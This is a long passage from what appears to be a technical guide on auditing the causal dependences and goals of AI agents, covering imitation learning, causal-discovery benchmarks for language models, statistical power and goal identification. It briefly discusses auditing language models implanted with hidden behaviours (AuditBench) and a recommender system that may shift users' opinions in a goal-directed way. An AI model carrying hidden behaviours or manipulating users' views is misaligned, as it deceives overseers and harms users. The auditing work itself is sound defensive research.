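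The second stage searches for the right mask in one of two ways. In the first, the researchers run a mixture of the policies, ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most, and then favour masks whose policies match the expert's answers. In the second, they run one policy at a time and record its total reward. After each run, they fit a linear regression of reward on the entries of the mask, then draw the next mask, favouring inputs that seem to raise the reward. The regression needs only one weight per input, plus a constant, instead of a score for each of the 2ⁿ masks. However, it treats each input's contribution as separate, so it could undervalue two inputs that help only together.

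In two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, both searches found the right inputs. After tens of runs, the reward search performed nearly as well as a network that never saw the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a rival method, needed about 1,500 runs to match it on Hopper. In the three Atari games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The reward search then fully recovered the lost performance in Pong and UpNDown and improved performance in Enduro. Asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games. The researchers attribute this to the fact that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

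The PC algorithm would fail here. In MountainCar, the irrelevant input shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's action, more than one of the two real causes, which shared 0.38. Once the previous state and action were known, each of the three inputs shared less than 0.03 bits with the expert's action, because the current state followed almost entirely from the previous one. PC would therefore wrongly conclude that the expert used none of the inputs.

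#### Adapting the method to an audit

This method looks for the inputs that a policy should use, which may differ from the inputs that an existing policy does use. For example, agent A in the grass-sand experiment follows the floor, but a reward search run in mazes with all four combinations of floor and pill would select the pill, because following the pill earns the reward.

An auditor can adapt the first search by treating the agent as the expert. The auditor trains a masked network on the agent's logs to predict its actions, which gives a predictor for every possible parent set without fitting each one separately. Comparing the predictors on held-out records eliminates many of the sets. The auditor then tests the agent in situations where the remaining predictors' predictions differ. For agent A, the floor-only and pill-only predictors would fit the logs equally well, but their predictions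 would differ in any maze with a combination of floor and pill that isn't in the logs. A single run in such a maze would almost settle which predictor is right.

#### The robotic version

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the reward search to two simulated robot arms, one of which picks up a red cube and passes it to the other. During training, six irrelevant cubes lay on the table. A standard imitation method completed 89% of transfers with those cubes present but only 23% once the researchers removed them. With masking and the reward search, the figures were 96% and 82%.

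Roughly two-fifths of this gain came from training with random masks rather than from finding the right inputs. With a randomly chosen mask, the robot still completed 48% of transfers without the extra cubes. Training on scenes with varied numbers of extra cubes reached 91%, better than the search, when many of those scenes had few extra cubes.

The mask covered 153,600 image features produced by a neural network, and the researchers didn't try to make each feature correspond to an object. This let them skip a difficult step, but a person can't tell from the selected mask what the robot responds to, so an audit needs inputs that people can name.

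### Language models as experimenters

An auditor could also have a language model choose the experiments. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark closest to an audit. A model has to find the direct causes of one outcome and estimate their effects on a limited budget. It can request observational records, or use more of the budget to run an experiment that sets variables of the model's choice to two different combinations of values. The relationships are linear, no variables are hidden, and the variable names are meaningless, so the model can't rely on general knowledge.

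A simple classical procedure varies each candidate while holding the others fixed, then runs a t-test with a Bonferroni correction. It found exactly the right parents in 299 of 300 trials at the standard budget, but in only 60 at a fifth of that budget.

The best language model, GPT-6 Astra, did equally well, finding exactly the right parents in every run of one comparison. Two other models also held variables fixed without prompting, but they found exactly the right parents in only 60% and 53% of runs. Several others rarely or never ran an experiment that held variables fixed. When Liu and colleagues gave three of these a written five-step procedure, the models ran about three to five such experiments per task and succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks.

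In tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, identified the parents in 14 of 15 tasks when the researchers supplied experiments that held the other candidates fixed. When the supplied experiments let the other variables respond, it succeeded in nine of 15, because it sometimes mistook an indirect cause for a parent. When it designed its own experiments, it succeeded 17% of the time, rising to 78% with a budget 125 times larger. With the larger budget it tested more candidates but still hardly ever held other variables fixed, and most of its remaining errors came from tests that let them vary. Limiting how many samples it could take at once also helped and used less budget, raising its success from 21% to 64% in another set of runs.

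Across all the models, the researchers attribute 94.5% of errors to inadequate evidence and few to misreading good evidence. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because they count a variable as untested if the model settled it by regression on observational records.

#### Whole graphs

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) poses the harder task of recovering every arrow among four to seven variables from at most 50 observational records and a few experiments. Each experiment can set only one variable. The classical method ran PC, then repeatedly intervened on the variable with the most undirected links. The last column of the table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the two columns before it.

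| Method | Share of reported arrows that are real | Share of real arrows reported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Random graph | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing. Experiments didn't help Sonnet, which scored slightly higher, at 0.36, from observation alone. Sonnet beat the classical method, PC, at the two levels with the fewest records, where PC's tests are weakest. Neither model is among the strongest now available, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the easier task suggest that these scores would be a poor guide to how current models would perform.

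*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) shows why correct predictions are weak evidence that a model has found the right causal graph. In its task, a model must predict one property of a simulated crystal and state the causal graph behind it. With six variables and observation alone, GPT-5.2 predicted the property correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could also run experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but the F1 rose to 0.80. Both successful and failed runs used only about half of the available experiments, and failed runs often ended with a graph that contradicted the model's own data. Requiring one check against the data before answering raised a smaller model's accuracy on four-variable tasks from 48% to 60%.

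#### Questions instead of experiments

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) combines a language model with the Bayesian method described above. The model proposes candidate graphs from a written list of correlations and independences. A separate program compares questions of the form "does this variable change if we set that one?" and sends the model the one with the largest expected information gain. The program then multiplies each graph's probability by 0.9 if the graph predicted the model's answer and by 0.1 if it did not, before choosing the next question.

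On a benchmark of written causal puzzles, this raised one model's F1 from 0.34 to 0.93, about the same as a smaller model trained on 200,000 examples. But the method uses the language model's own answers in place of experimental results, and the update assumes that the errors in those answers are independent. If the model misinterprets the premises, it may give consistently wrong answers, and the program would treat each one as further evidence. The paper's results on larger graphs are hard to interpret because every statement in that test set is false, so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

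### Should a language model draw the conclusions?

Researchers disagree about how much of causal discovery language models should do. Deb and colleagues cite two 2023 papers on the question. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues report good results when models judge which of two variables causes the other, while Matej Zečević and colleagues attribute such results to pattern matching.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the strictest position. It argues that a language model should never decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points, and that a discovery algorithm shouldn't use the model's answers as prior knowledge. The paper does allow the model to help search for good graphs, for instance by suggesting where to start, as long as every decision is based on a statistical score or test.

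One of their arguments is that language models predict each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable from its parents alone. But they acknowledge that any distribution can be written in the word-by-word form, so this difference doesn't show that a model can't work out a graph. GPT-6 Astra's results are direct evidence against the general claim, at least for small linear systems.

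Their objection to using a model's opinions as prior knowledge is stronger. Someone who adds such opinions to a score like BIC has to decide how much weight to give them without knowing how reliable they are in a new case. The choice matters little with plenty of data, which outweighs any fixed prior, but with little data the model's guess may determine the result.

Roy and Parbhoo say that their method respects this restriction because the program, not the language model, selects the graph. That claim seems too strong. The program's only evidence for choosing between graphs is the language model's answers about what would change under an intervention, and each of those answers is itself a causal judgement.

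An audit can replace those answers with real experiments on the agent. A language model can suggest candidate variables, write pairs of requests and propose the next trial, while a test fixed in advance determines which dependences are reported. A bad suggestion wastes trials but doesn't put a false parent in the report. However, a variable that the model never suggests varying won't be tested, so the auditor should spend part of the budget on randomising every input that can be set, including those the model labels irrelevant.

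## Checking the result against known answers

An auditor normally can't look up what an agent's decisions depend on. To learn how often an audit procedure goes wrong, the auditor has to run it on cases where the answer is known. The simplest way to create such cases is to introduce the dependence on purpose.

### Planting a dependence

The easiest check replaces the agent with a short program that follows a written policy, such as the refund agent's. If the analysis then identifies tone as a cause of the program's decisions, the error is in the statistics. This check doesn't test the rewriting of messages, because the program takes F, V and T as inputs instead of text.

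A more realistic version adds a rule to the real agent. Suppose the auditor overturns a fifth of the refund agent's refusals whenever the order number is even. The agent refuses 60% of requests, so approval of even-numbered orders rises from 40% to 52%, and an audit that includes order number as a candidate should report it as a cause. The auditor should also include candidates that cannot affect the decision, such as a coin flip that the agent never sees. A procedure that tests at the 5% level should report each of these about 5% of the time.

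Researchers plant dependences in language models by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using preset weights for five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a condo. The models' actual weights were then estimated from their decisions by logistic regression. Across 100 kinds of choice, these estimates correlated with the preset weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The correlations fall short of 1 because either the training or the estimation was imperfect. An auditor who treats the preset weights as the truth may therefore blame the procedure being tested for failures of the training.

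Planting a behaviour can also fail altogether. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours for testing audit methods. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than a control model, Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed, so an audit that found nothing in the other six might have been right.

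The study's own detection method worked on all seven models. But seven successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, and the screening had already removed the models with the weakest behaviours.

Results also depend on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, so an auditor should implant dependences in more than one way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that nobody knows whether success on implanted behaviours carries over to natural ones. A dependence that arose in ordinary training may be weaker than an implanted one, or may appear only in combination with others.

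### Scoring a list of parents and a graph

Precision is the share of reported parents that are real, and recall is the share of real parents that the audit reported. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows you would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the result, so lower is better. For a list of parents, it is the number of false parents plus the number of missed ones. The refund agent's real parents are F and V.

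| Reported parents | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, V | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| F, V, T | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| F | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| F, T | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |

F1 drops more for the missed parent than for the false one here. That makes sense if follow-up experiments will check every reported parent. But if the results will be used to accuse a hiring agent of using applicants' sex, a false parent is much worse than a missed one. It is therefore better to report precision and recall separately.

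The same measures apply to a whole graph if we count arrows instead of parents. Suppose faults make customers angry, so the true arrows are F → T, F → A and V → A, and an algorithm finds all three but reverses the first, reporting T → F. The SHD is 1. Precision and recall are both 0.67, because the reversed arrow counts as one false arrow and one missed arrow. The action's parents are still all correct. With 20 inputs, an algorithm could also get the action's parents wrong and still score well, by recovering nearly all the arrows among the inputs.

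### What a null result means

If an experiment finds no effect of a variable, the agent may ignore the variable or the experiment may have been too small. To plan a large enough experiment, the auditor needs the approval rates p₁ and p₂ that it should be able to tell apart. Each rate belongs to one arm of the experiment, for instance cheap orders and expensive ones. The number of trials per arm is approximately

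n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

The refund agent approves 50% of cheap orders and 30% of expensive ones. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, which rounds up to 91 trials per arm. With 30 per arm, the test would miss the effect almost two times in three. Detecting a two-point difference near 40%, such as 39% against 41%, takes about 9,400 trials per arm. This is because halving the difference quadruples the number of trials needed.

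The number of trials needed also depends on which requests the auditor uses. If they all report a fault, the rates are 90% and 50%, and about 17 trials per arm are enough. If the auditor tests 20 candidates with a Bonferroni correction, the number needed per arm rises from 91 to 172, although all the candidates can share the same trials if the auditor randomises them together. The formula assumes the trials are independent. Submitting ten requests nine times each would reveal much more about those ten than about requests in general.

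Turning the formula around gives the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect when approval is near some rate p:

smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Near 40%, this is 19 percentage points with 100 trials per arm, 6 points with 1,000 and 2 points with 10,000.

After the experiment, the auditor should report a confidence interval. Suppose the agent approves 405 of 1,000 angry requests and 395 of 1,000 calm ones. The difference is 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 5.3 points. The auditor can report this interval as an estimate of the average effect of tone on approval for requests like those in the logs, but shouldn't conclude that the agent ignores tone, because the data are compatible with an average effect as large as 5.3 points.

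An auditor who chose a threshold in advance can test whether the average effect is smaller than that threshold in either direction. The usual rule is to accept this claim only if the whole 90% interval lies between the negative and positive values of the threshold, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it to about 5%. Here the 90% interval runs from −2.6 to 4.6, so the experiment supports the claim that the average effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction.

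However, an average effect of 5.3 points could come from a 53-point effect in a tenth of requests and none in the rest. Splitting the 2,000 trials by fault and order value leaves about 250 per arm in each of the four groups. The smallest detectable difference is then about 8 points in groups where the agent approves 10% or 90% of requests, and 13 points where it approves half. Those figures belong in the report too, because direct dependence requires a difference in only one setting.

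### Repeating the analysis

Some checks don't require a known answer. The auditor can draw a new sample from the logs with replacement, rerun the analysis, and repeat this many times to see how often the analysis identifies each variable as a parent. If the agent acts over several steps, the auditor should sample whole runs instead of single steps.

These counts are easy to misread because each new sample, drawn with replacement, adds its own noise to the noise already in the logs. A variable that the agent ignores will therefore pass a 5% test in about 17% of samples. Drawing half the records without replacement brings this back to about 5%, but misses more real parents. Neither method reduces bias from a hidden common cause.

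Leaving out variables instead of records can expose this kind of bias. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara et al., 2023) proposes running a discovery algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checking whether the resulting graphs can all be true. Suppose the refund logs lack F but record the time of day. When PC runs without the time of day, it reports that tone affects the decision. When the time of day is included, PC finds arrows into tone from both the time of day and the decision, which means tone can't affect the decision. The contradiction shows that one of PC's assumptions has failed, in this case that there are no hidden common causes.

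Faller and colleagues prove that such contradictions can expose errors caused by false assumptions or too little data. Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for a graph to be correct, because wrong graphs can agree with one another.

### Predicting experiments held back from the analysis

An auditor can use a list of parents, together with approval rates fitted to the data, to predict what the agent will do in new situations. The auditor can test these predictions by leaving some experiments out of the analysis and writing down a prediction for each one.

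Suppose one auditor concludes that the refund agent uses F and V, and another concludes that it uses only F. For 100 calm requests that report a fault on an expensive order, the first auditor predicts 50 approvals and the second predicts 70. The count would usually vary by about five by chance, so one batch is enough to choose between the two conclusions.

The held-back data should be of a different kind from the data in the analysis. An auditor whose logs lack F might conclude that the agent uses tone and order value. A model based on that conclusion would predict a held-back tenth of the logs correctly, because the same correlations hold there, but it would fail once someone set the tone by coin flip.

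Predictions should also be compared with a baseline. *Would this change your answer?* measures an interpretability tool by how much better an AI agent predicts a model's behaviour with the tool than without it. Similarly, if an agent approves 95% of all requests, an audit that predicts its decisions with 95% accuracy does no better than predicting approval every time.

### How simulated data flattered some algorithms

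Most of the evidence on discovery algorithms in general comes from simulated systems, because researchers know the true graph when they wrote it themselves. But simulations can contain clues that real data lack. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found one that explains much of the apparent success of NOTEARS and similar methods.

In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, so variance tends to increase along the arrows. If B = 1.5 × A + noise, and A and the noise each have a variance of 1, then B has a variance of 3.25. NOTEARS minimizes squared prediction error over graphs. The error for A → B is the variance of A plus the variance of B that remains once A is known, which is 1 + 1 = 2. For B → A it is 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so minimizing the error gives the right direction.

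Multiplying A by 10, as if someone had recorded it in millimetres instead of centimetres, changes the errors to 101 for A → B and 34 for B → A. The method then chooses the wrong direction, even though the causes haven't changed.

Reisach and colleagues call the underlying pattern varsortability and measure it as the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order, and 0.5 is about what chance would give. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice. A crude method did as well as NOTEARS and its relative GOLEM by sorting the variables by variance and regressing each one on those before it. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, the sorting method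 did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS also did far worse.

On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57. In the refund logs, F, V and T each have a variance of 0.25 and the decision has 0.24, so sorting by variance would put the decision before its causes.

An auditor who knows that the action comes last doesn't need variance to tell which way its arrows point. But anyone who tests a method on simulated agents should rescale the variables and check that the answer stays the same. Rescaling doesn't remove every clue to causal direction, though. Reisach and colleagues show that in simulated chains, correlations between neighbours tend to get stronger along the causal direction, even after rescaling.

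### A benchmark of 1,200 systems

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods on three families of simulated systems. The synthetic family has 1,000 systems of 10 to 100 unnamed variables. Another 100 systems represent operations such as running a hospital or responding to wildfire smoke, and 100 more are built around scientific formulas. The same researchers developed one of the methods, TabCausal (*TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

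Each method received 1,000 observational records per system. Methods that can use experiments also ran on a mixed dataset, in which 200 interventional records replaced 200 of the observational ones. Both datasets were the same size, so comparing the results shows the effect of replacing some observations with experiments rather than adding experiments to the original data.

The table gives average F1 for seven of the methods. Where there are two numbers, the second is for the mixed data. The last column covers 13 real datasets, without their experimental records.

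| Method | Synthetic | Operations | Formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.45 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.34 |
| GIES | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.52 | 0.26 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| IGSP | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.18 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

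FoundCause, TabCausal and CDFM are neural networks trained on large collections of simulated systems to produce a graph directly from a dataset. NOTEARS, which isn't in the table, scored 0.28 on the synthetic family, the same as regression in a random order.

#### Why experiments helped so little

GIES, the score-based search that combines logs and experiments, gained at most 0.05 from the experiments. Their design partly explains the small gain. Each interventional record sets one variable, chosen from a small pool. In systems of 10 variables, the pool contains two to four, and each is set in 50 to 100 records. In systems of 100, the pool contains eight to 20, each is set in only 10 to 25 records, and no experiment sets the other 80 or more. Accordingly, GIES improved from 0.49 to 0.55 on systems of 10 variables and fell from 0.47 to 0.44 on systems of 100.

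Li and colleagues found a much larger benefit in their earlier paper, where GIES's score rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on a different set of simulated operations. NOTEARS, which reports few arrows, had an SHD of 12 on the earlier graphs and 38 on the newer ones, so the earlier graphs were probably smaller. The benefit of experiments seems to depend heavily on how many variables they cover.

Another test used 100 systems of 30 variables and set two to four variables in each interventional record. The F1 score of IGSP, an algorithm that searches over orderings of the variables, fell from 0.40 to 0.13. Li and colleagues think IGSP's tests need more records per experiment than this design provides, since most combinations of variables occur only a few times. The F1 scores of GIES and TabCausal barely changed. An auditor can therefore use joint interventions, but should choose a method that can pool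 trials with different combinations.

#### Results on real data

FoundCause performed best on all three simulated families when methods had only observational data. On real data, it scored 0.21, almost the same as regression in a random order.

One possible explanation is that the simulations resembled the network's training data. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing the network's results on the kinds of synthetic system its developers say they trained it on with its results on kinds they don't mention. It led four classical methods by about 60% on both. This makes simple memorisation less likely, but all these systems came from one generator and may share features that real data lack. The real datasets are also an imperfect test, because their published graphs come from experts or experiments and may contain mistakes.

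The Sachs dataset records signalling proteins in individual cells, including cells in which researchers had intervened on a protein. With the interventional records included, the seven methods that can use them had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.41. Adding those records raised GIES's F1 from 0.18 to 0.37. Viñas Torné and colleagues report that PACER matches or exceeds the best existing methods on protein-signalling data, but judging by these scores, a method could do that and still get many arrows wrong.

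The Causal Chambers are two physical devices, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel, built for testing these methods. Adding interventional records raised the F1 of GIES from 0.45 to 0.53 in the light tunnel. In the wind tunnel, its recall rose from 0.26 to 0.60, but its precision fell from 0.17 to 0.12 and its SHD from the true graph rose from 81 to 197. A method can also get a low SHD by reporting very few arrows. IGSP had an SHD of only 42 in the wind tunnel with no correct arrows, apparently because it reported none and the true graph has 42.

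### Whether these scores carry over to audits

An F1 of about 0.5 would be a poor result for an audit, but an audit should do better. The benchmark scores methods on every arrow among as many as 100 variables, while an auditor needs only the arrows that point to the action. Li and colleagues also assign random directions to any links that PC and GIES leave undirected, which lowers these methods' scores, but an auditor already knows those directions from the order of events.

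An auditor can often also run thousands of trials and set every input in each one. With enough of these trials, the simple classical procedure in *Causal Discovery Bench* nearly always found exactly the right parents. Collecting more observations does not replace such trials. On systems of 30 variables, GIES had an F1 of 0.49 with both 1,000 and 10,000 records.

Audits are harder than the benchmark in other ways too. The benchmark gives methods every variable in the system, already defined at the right level of detail, whereas an auditor has to decide what counts as an angry message and may leave out a variable that matters. The benchmark's main experiments also change exactly the intended variable, which rewriting a message may not do.

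Causal discovery is also harder when inputs interact. GIES scored 0.59 on arrows whose effects add up and 0.27 on arrows whose effects follow a small decision tree, probably because the scoring function it usually uses assumes linear effects. The refund agent's policy is a small decision tree, since order value matters only if the customer reports a fault. The auditor can avoid the problem with three yes-or-no inputs by fitting a separate approval rate to every combination, but this is impossible with 50 inputs, so the auditor has to make some assumption about how their effects combine.

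The benchmark is therefore more useful for choosing a method than for estimating how often an audit will be wrong. An auditor can estimate that better by planting 20 dependences in the agent, at the strengths they care about, than by relying on any published score. Even if the procedure finds all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of dependences like them.

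## Recovering an agent's goals and its model of the world

The methods described so far treat an agent's policy as fixed and look for the inputs that change its action. They show how the agent reacts to a situation, but not what it is trying to achieve. To find the agent's goals, an auditor has to ask which facts about the world would lead it to adopt a different policy.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

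### The mouse and the cheese

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's utility (U), the quantity it tries to maximise, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

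P(cheese | go right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | go left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that has learned these odds always goes right. It chooses without seeing anything, so an audit of its inputs would find no parents of its decision.

An ordinary intervention changes a variable in a single trial, after the mouse has learned its policy. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left in one trial, the mouse still goes right. A mechanism intervention is a lasting change to how the environment works, which the agent can learn about and adapt its policy to. If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1 in every trial, going left now finds the cheese 70% of the time, so the mouse learns to go left. If the experimenter lowers p to 0.25 instead, the mouse usually slips away from the side it chose, so it also learns to go left. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse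 learns to go right.

### Identifying decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a second variable that represents its mechanism, the rule that determines the first variable's value from its parents. The mechanism of X is set by p, the mechanism of U is set by q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy.

The experimenter then finds the arrows by leave-one-out discovery. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, including the mechanisms, and changes only W. If V's distribution changes in at least one setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws the arrow. This extends the earlier definition of direct dependence to mechanisms. For the mouse, the procedure finds arrows from both p and q to the policy.

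The mouse's position matters to it only as a way to get the cheese. To separate ends from means, the procedure labels some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter makes everything that W directly affects ignore W.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism after the experimenter makes everything that V directly affects ignore V.

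The arrow from p fails the first test because if the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care how often it slips. The arrow from q passes both tests. Nothing is downstream of U, so the first test changes nothing. In the second, the ice carries the mouse left or right regardless of its choice, so the cheese's location no longer affects its policy.

A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a goal if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The procedure therefore identifies D as a decision and U as its goal, and X as neither.

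These labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If U is left out, nothing on the list lies downstream of X, the mouse's position, so the procedure would label X as the mouse's goal. An auditor who finds a goal this way should check whether it is only a means to something missing from the list.

The procedure can also correct a safety analysis. A system that recommends content might push users towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. A causal diagram of this design seemed to show that the system had no incentive to change users' opinions, but the diagram left out how the user model was made. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train such models on past clicks. If recommendations changed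 people's opinions differently, those clicks would be different, which would change the user model and therefore the policy the system learns. By their test, the system may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

### The assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision that affects one of its own goals, and separate agents don't share goals.
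- Every agent chooses the best available policy after any combination of mechanism interventions.
- An agent that is indifferent between several policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, and the agents can learn of the change.

The third assumption matters because the labelling tests make the mouse's choice irrelevant. A mouse that then switched sides at random might seem to be responding to the cheese.

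Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. It fails when a robot has the same goal as the person it helps, and the procedure then treats them as a single agent. It also fails when each of two agents affects only the other's goal, and the procedure can then miss one of them.

For an auditor, the second and fifth assumptions are probably harder to meet. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, let alone in every altered environment. The fifth assumption requires control over the whole environment, including parts that only a simulator could change, such as how customers respond to a refusal. The auditor can relax these requirements if some false positives are acceptable. One intervention that changes the agent's best policy is enough to detect a decision, provided that the agent can respond to it and the result matters enough to its goals.

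### Frozen policies and training processes

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is cold. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, so it isn't an agent under this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning is an agent, but the learned policy generally isn't one once training has ended.

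An auditor who can't retrain the system therefore can't use this method to find the goals of most frozen policies. The exceptions are policies that adapt while running, for example by remembering earlier trials. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because one can tell them what has changed. The same approach might work for a language model, if it treats the auditor's description of the change as true.

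An auditor who retrains a system learns about the goal of the training process, which the deployed policy may not share. Suppose the auditor takes agent A from the grass-sand experiment and retrains it in mazes where grass means that the pill is on the right. The new agent will turn right on grass because the reward is there. The auditor would correctly conclude that the goal of training is to reach the pill, but the original agent A would still turn left on grass wherever the pill was. To predict what the original agent will do, the auditor still needs to know which inputs its decisions depend on.

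### The number of experiments

The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms, so leave-one-out discovery has to check 30 ordered pairs. Even if each of the six had only two settings, each target would need 32 experiments, one for each way of fixing the other five, for a total of 192.

Most of these are unnecessary for an auditor who built the simulator and knows how it works. The auditor only has to find how the policy responds to the other two mechanisms. If we allow only deterministic rules, the ice can carry the mouse to the side it chose, to the opposite side, always to the left or always to the right. The cheese can be on the right, on the left, on both sides or on neither. Training a mouse in each of the 16 combinations is enough to find and label both arrows.

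The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of environment variables. Ten variables that each have one yes-or-no parent give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million training runs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out discovery isn't necessarily the most efficient approach, and search strategies like those described earlier could reduce the number of runs.

Testing one suspected goal takes far less work. The auditor could train the recommendation system on two simulated populations that differ only in how recommendations change people's opinions, then compare the resulting policies. Training is partly random, so the auditor would need several runs for each population to tell a real difference from chance.

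### Reconstructing the environment from an agent's choices

An auditor who already knows an agent's goal can also use the agent's choices to learn how its environment works. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that the choices of a sufficiently adaptable agent are enough to recover a causal model of its environment, meaning a causal graph and the probability of each variable given its parents.

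The shifts change each affected variable regardless of the other variables' values, for instance by fixing its value or swapping two of its values. A mixture applies one of several such changes at random, with probabilities that the experimenter chooses. For each shift, the experimenter tells the agent what has changed and records its policy. The experimenter also knows the agent's utility function and the list of environment variables, which must include all common causes. The agent need not observe all of these variables.

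The proof makes two further assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that influences its utility, which holds for a program that classifies images but not for a robot that moves objects. The second is that no single policy is best in every version of the environment. The online explainer *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* calls the first assumption "pretty major" and the second "very reasonable".

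Theorem 1 covers agents that choose the best policy after every mixture of shifts. For almost all tasks, one can identify from their policies the complete causal model of every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions require an exact coincidence. For example, a variable might affect how much the agent's reward varies but not its average, so an agent that maximises average reward would ignore it.

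Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. Regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy and that of the agent's policy. If regret never exceeds some δ, the agent's policies identify an approximate model. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Its graph can lack weak arrows but contains no false ones.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with an approximate causal model can work out policies with low regret for any such shift, and for other goals in the same environment.

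#### Finding the point where the decision switches

The proof works by mixing two shifts that lead to different decisions and finding the mixture at which the agent switches decisions. The following example uses numbers from a worked example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). Suppose an agent predicts whether a product works, without seeing it, and earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In batch 1, 70% of the products work, but the auditor doesn't know this and wants to find it from the agent's predictions.

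The auditor tells the agent that the product comes from batch 1 with probability q, and that otherwise someone has deliberately broken it. The probability that it works is then 0.7q. The agent should predict that it works if this is above 0.5, so it switches at

q = 0.5 / 0.7 = 5/7, or about 0.71.

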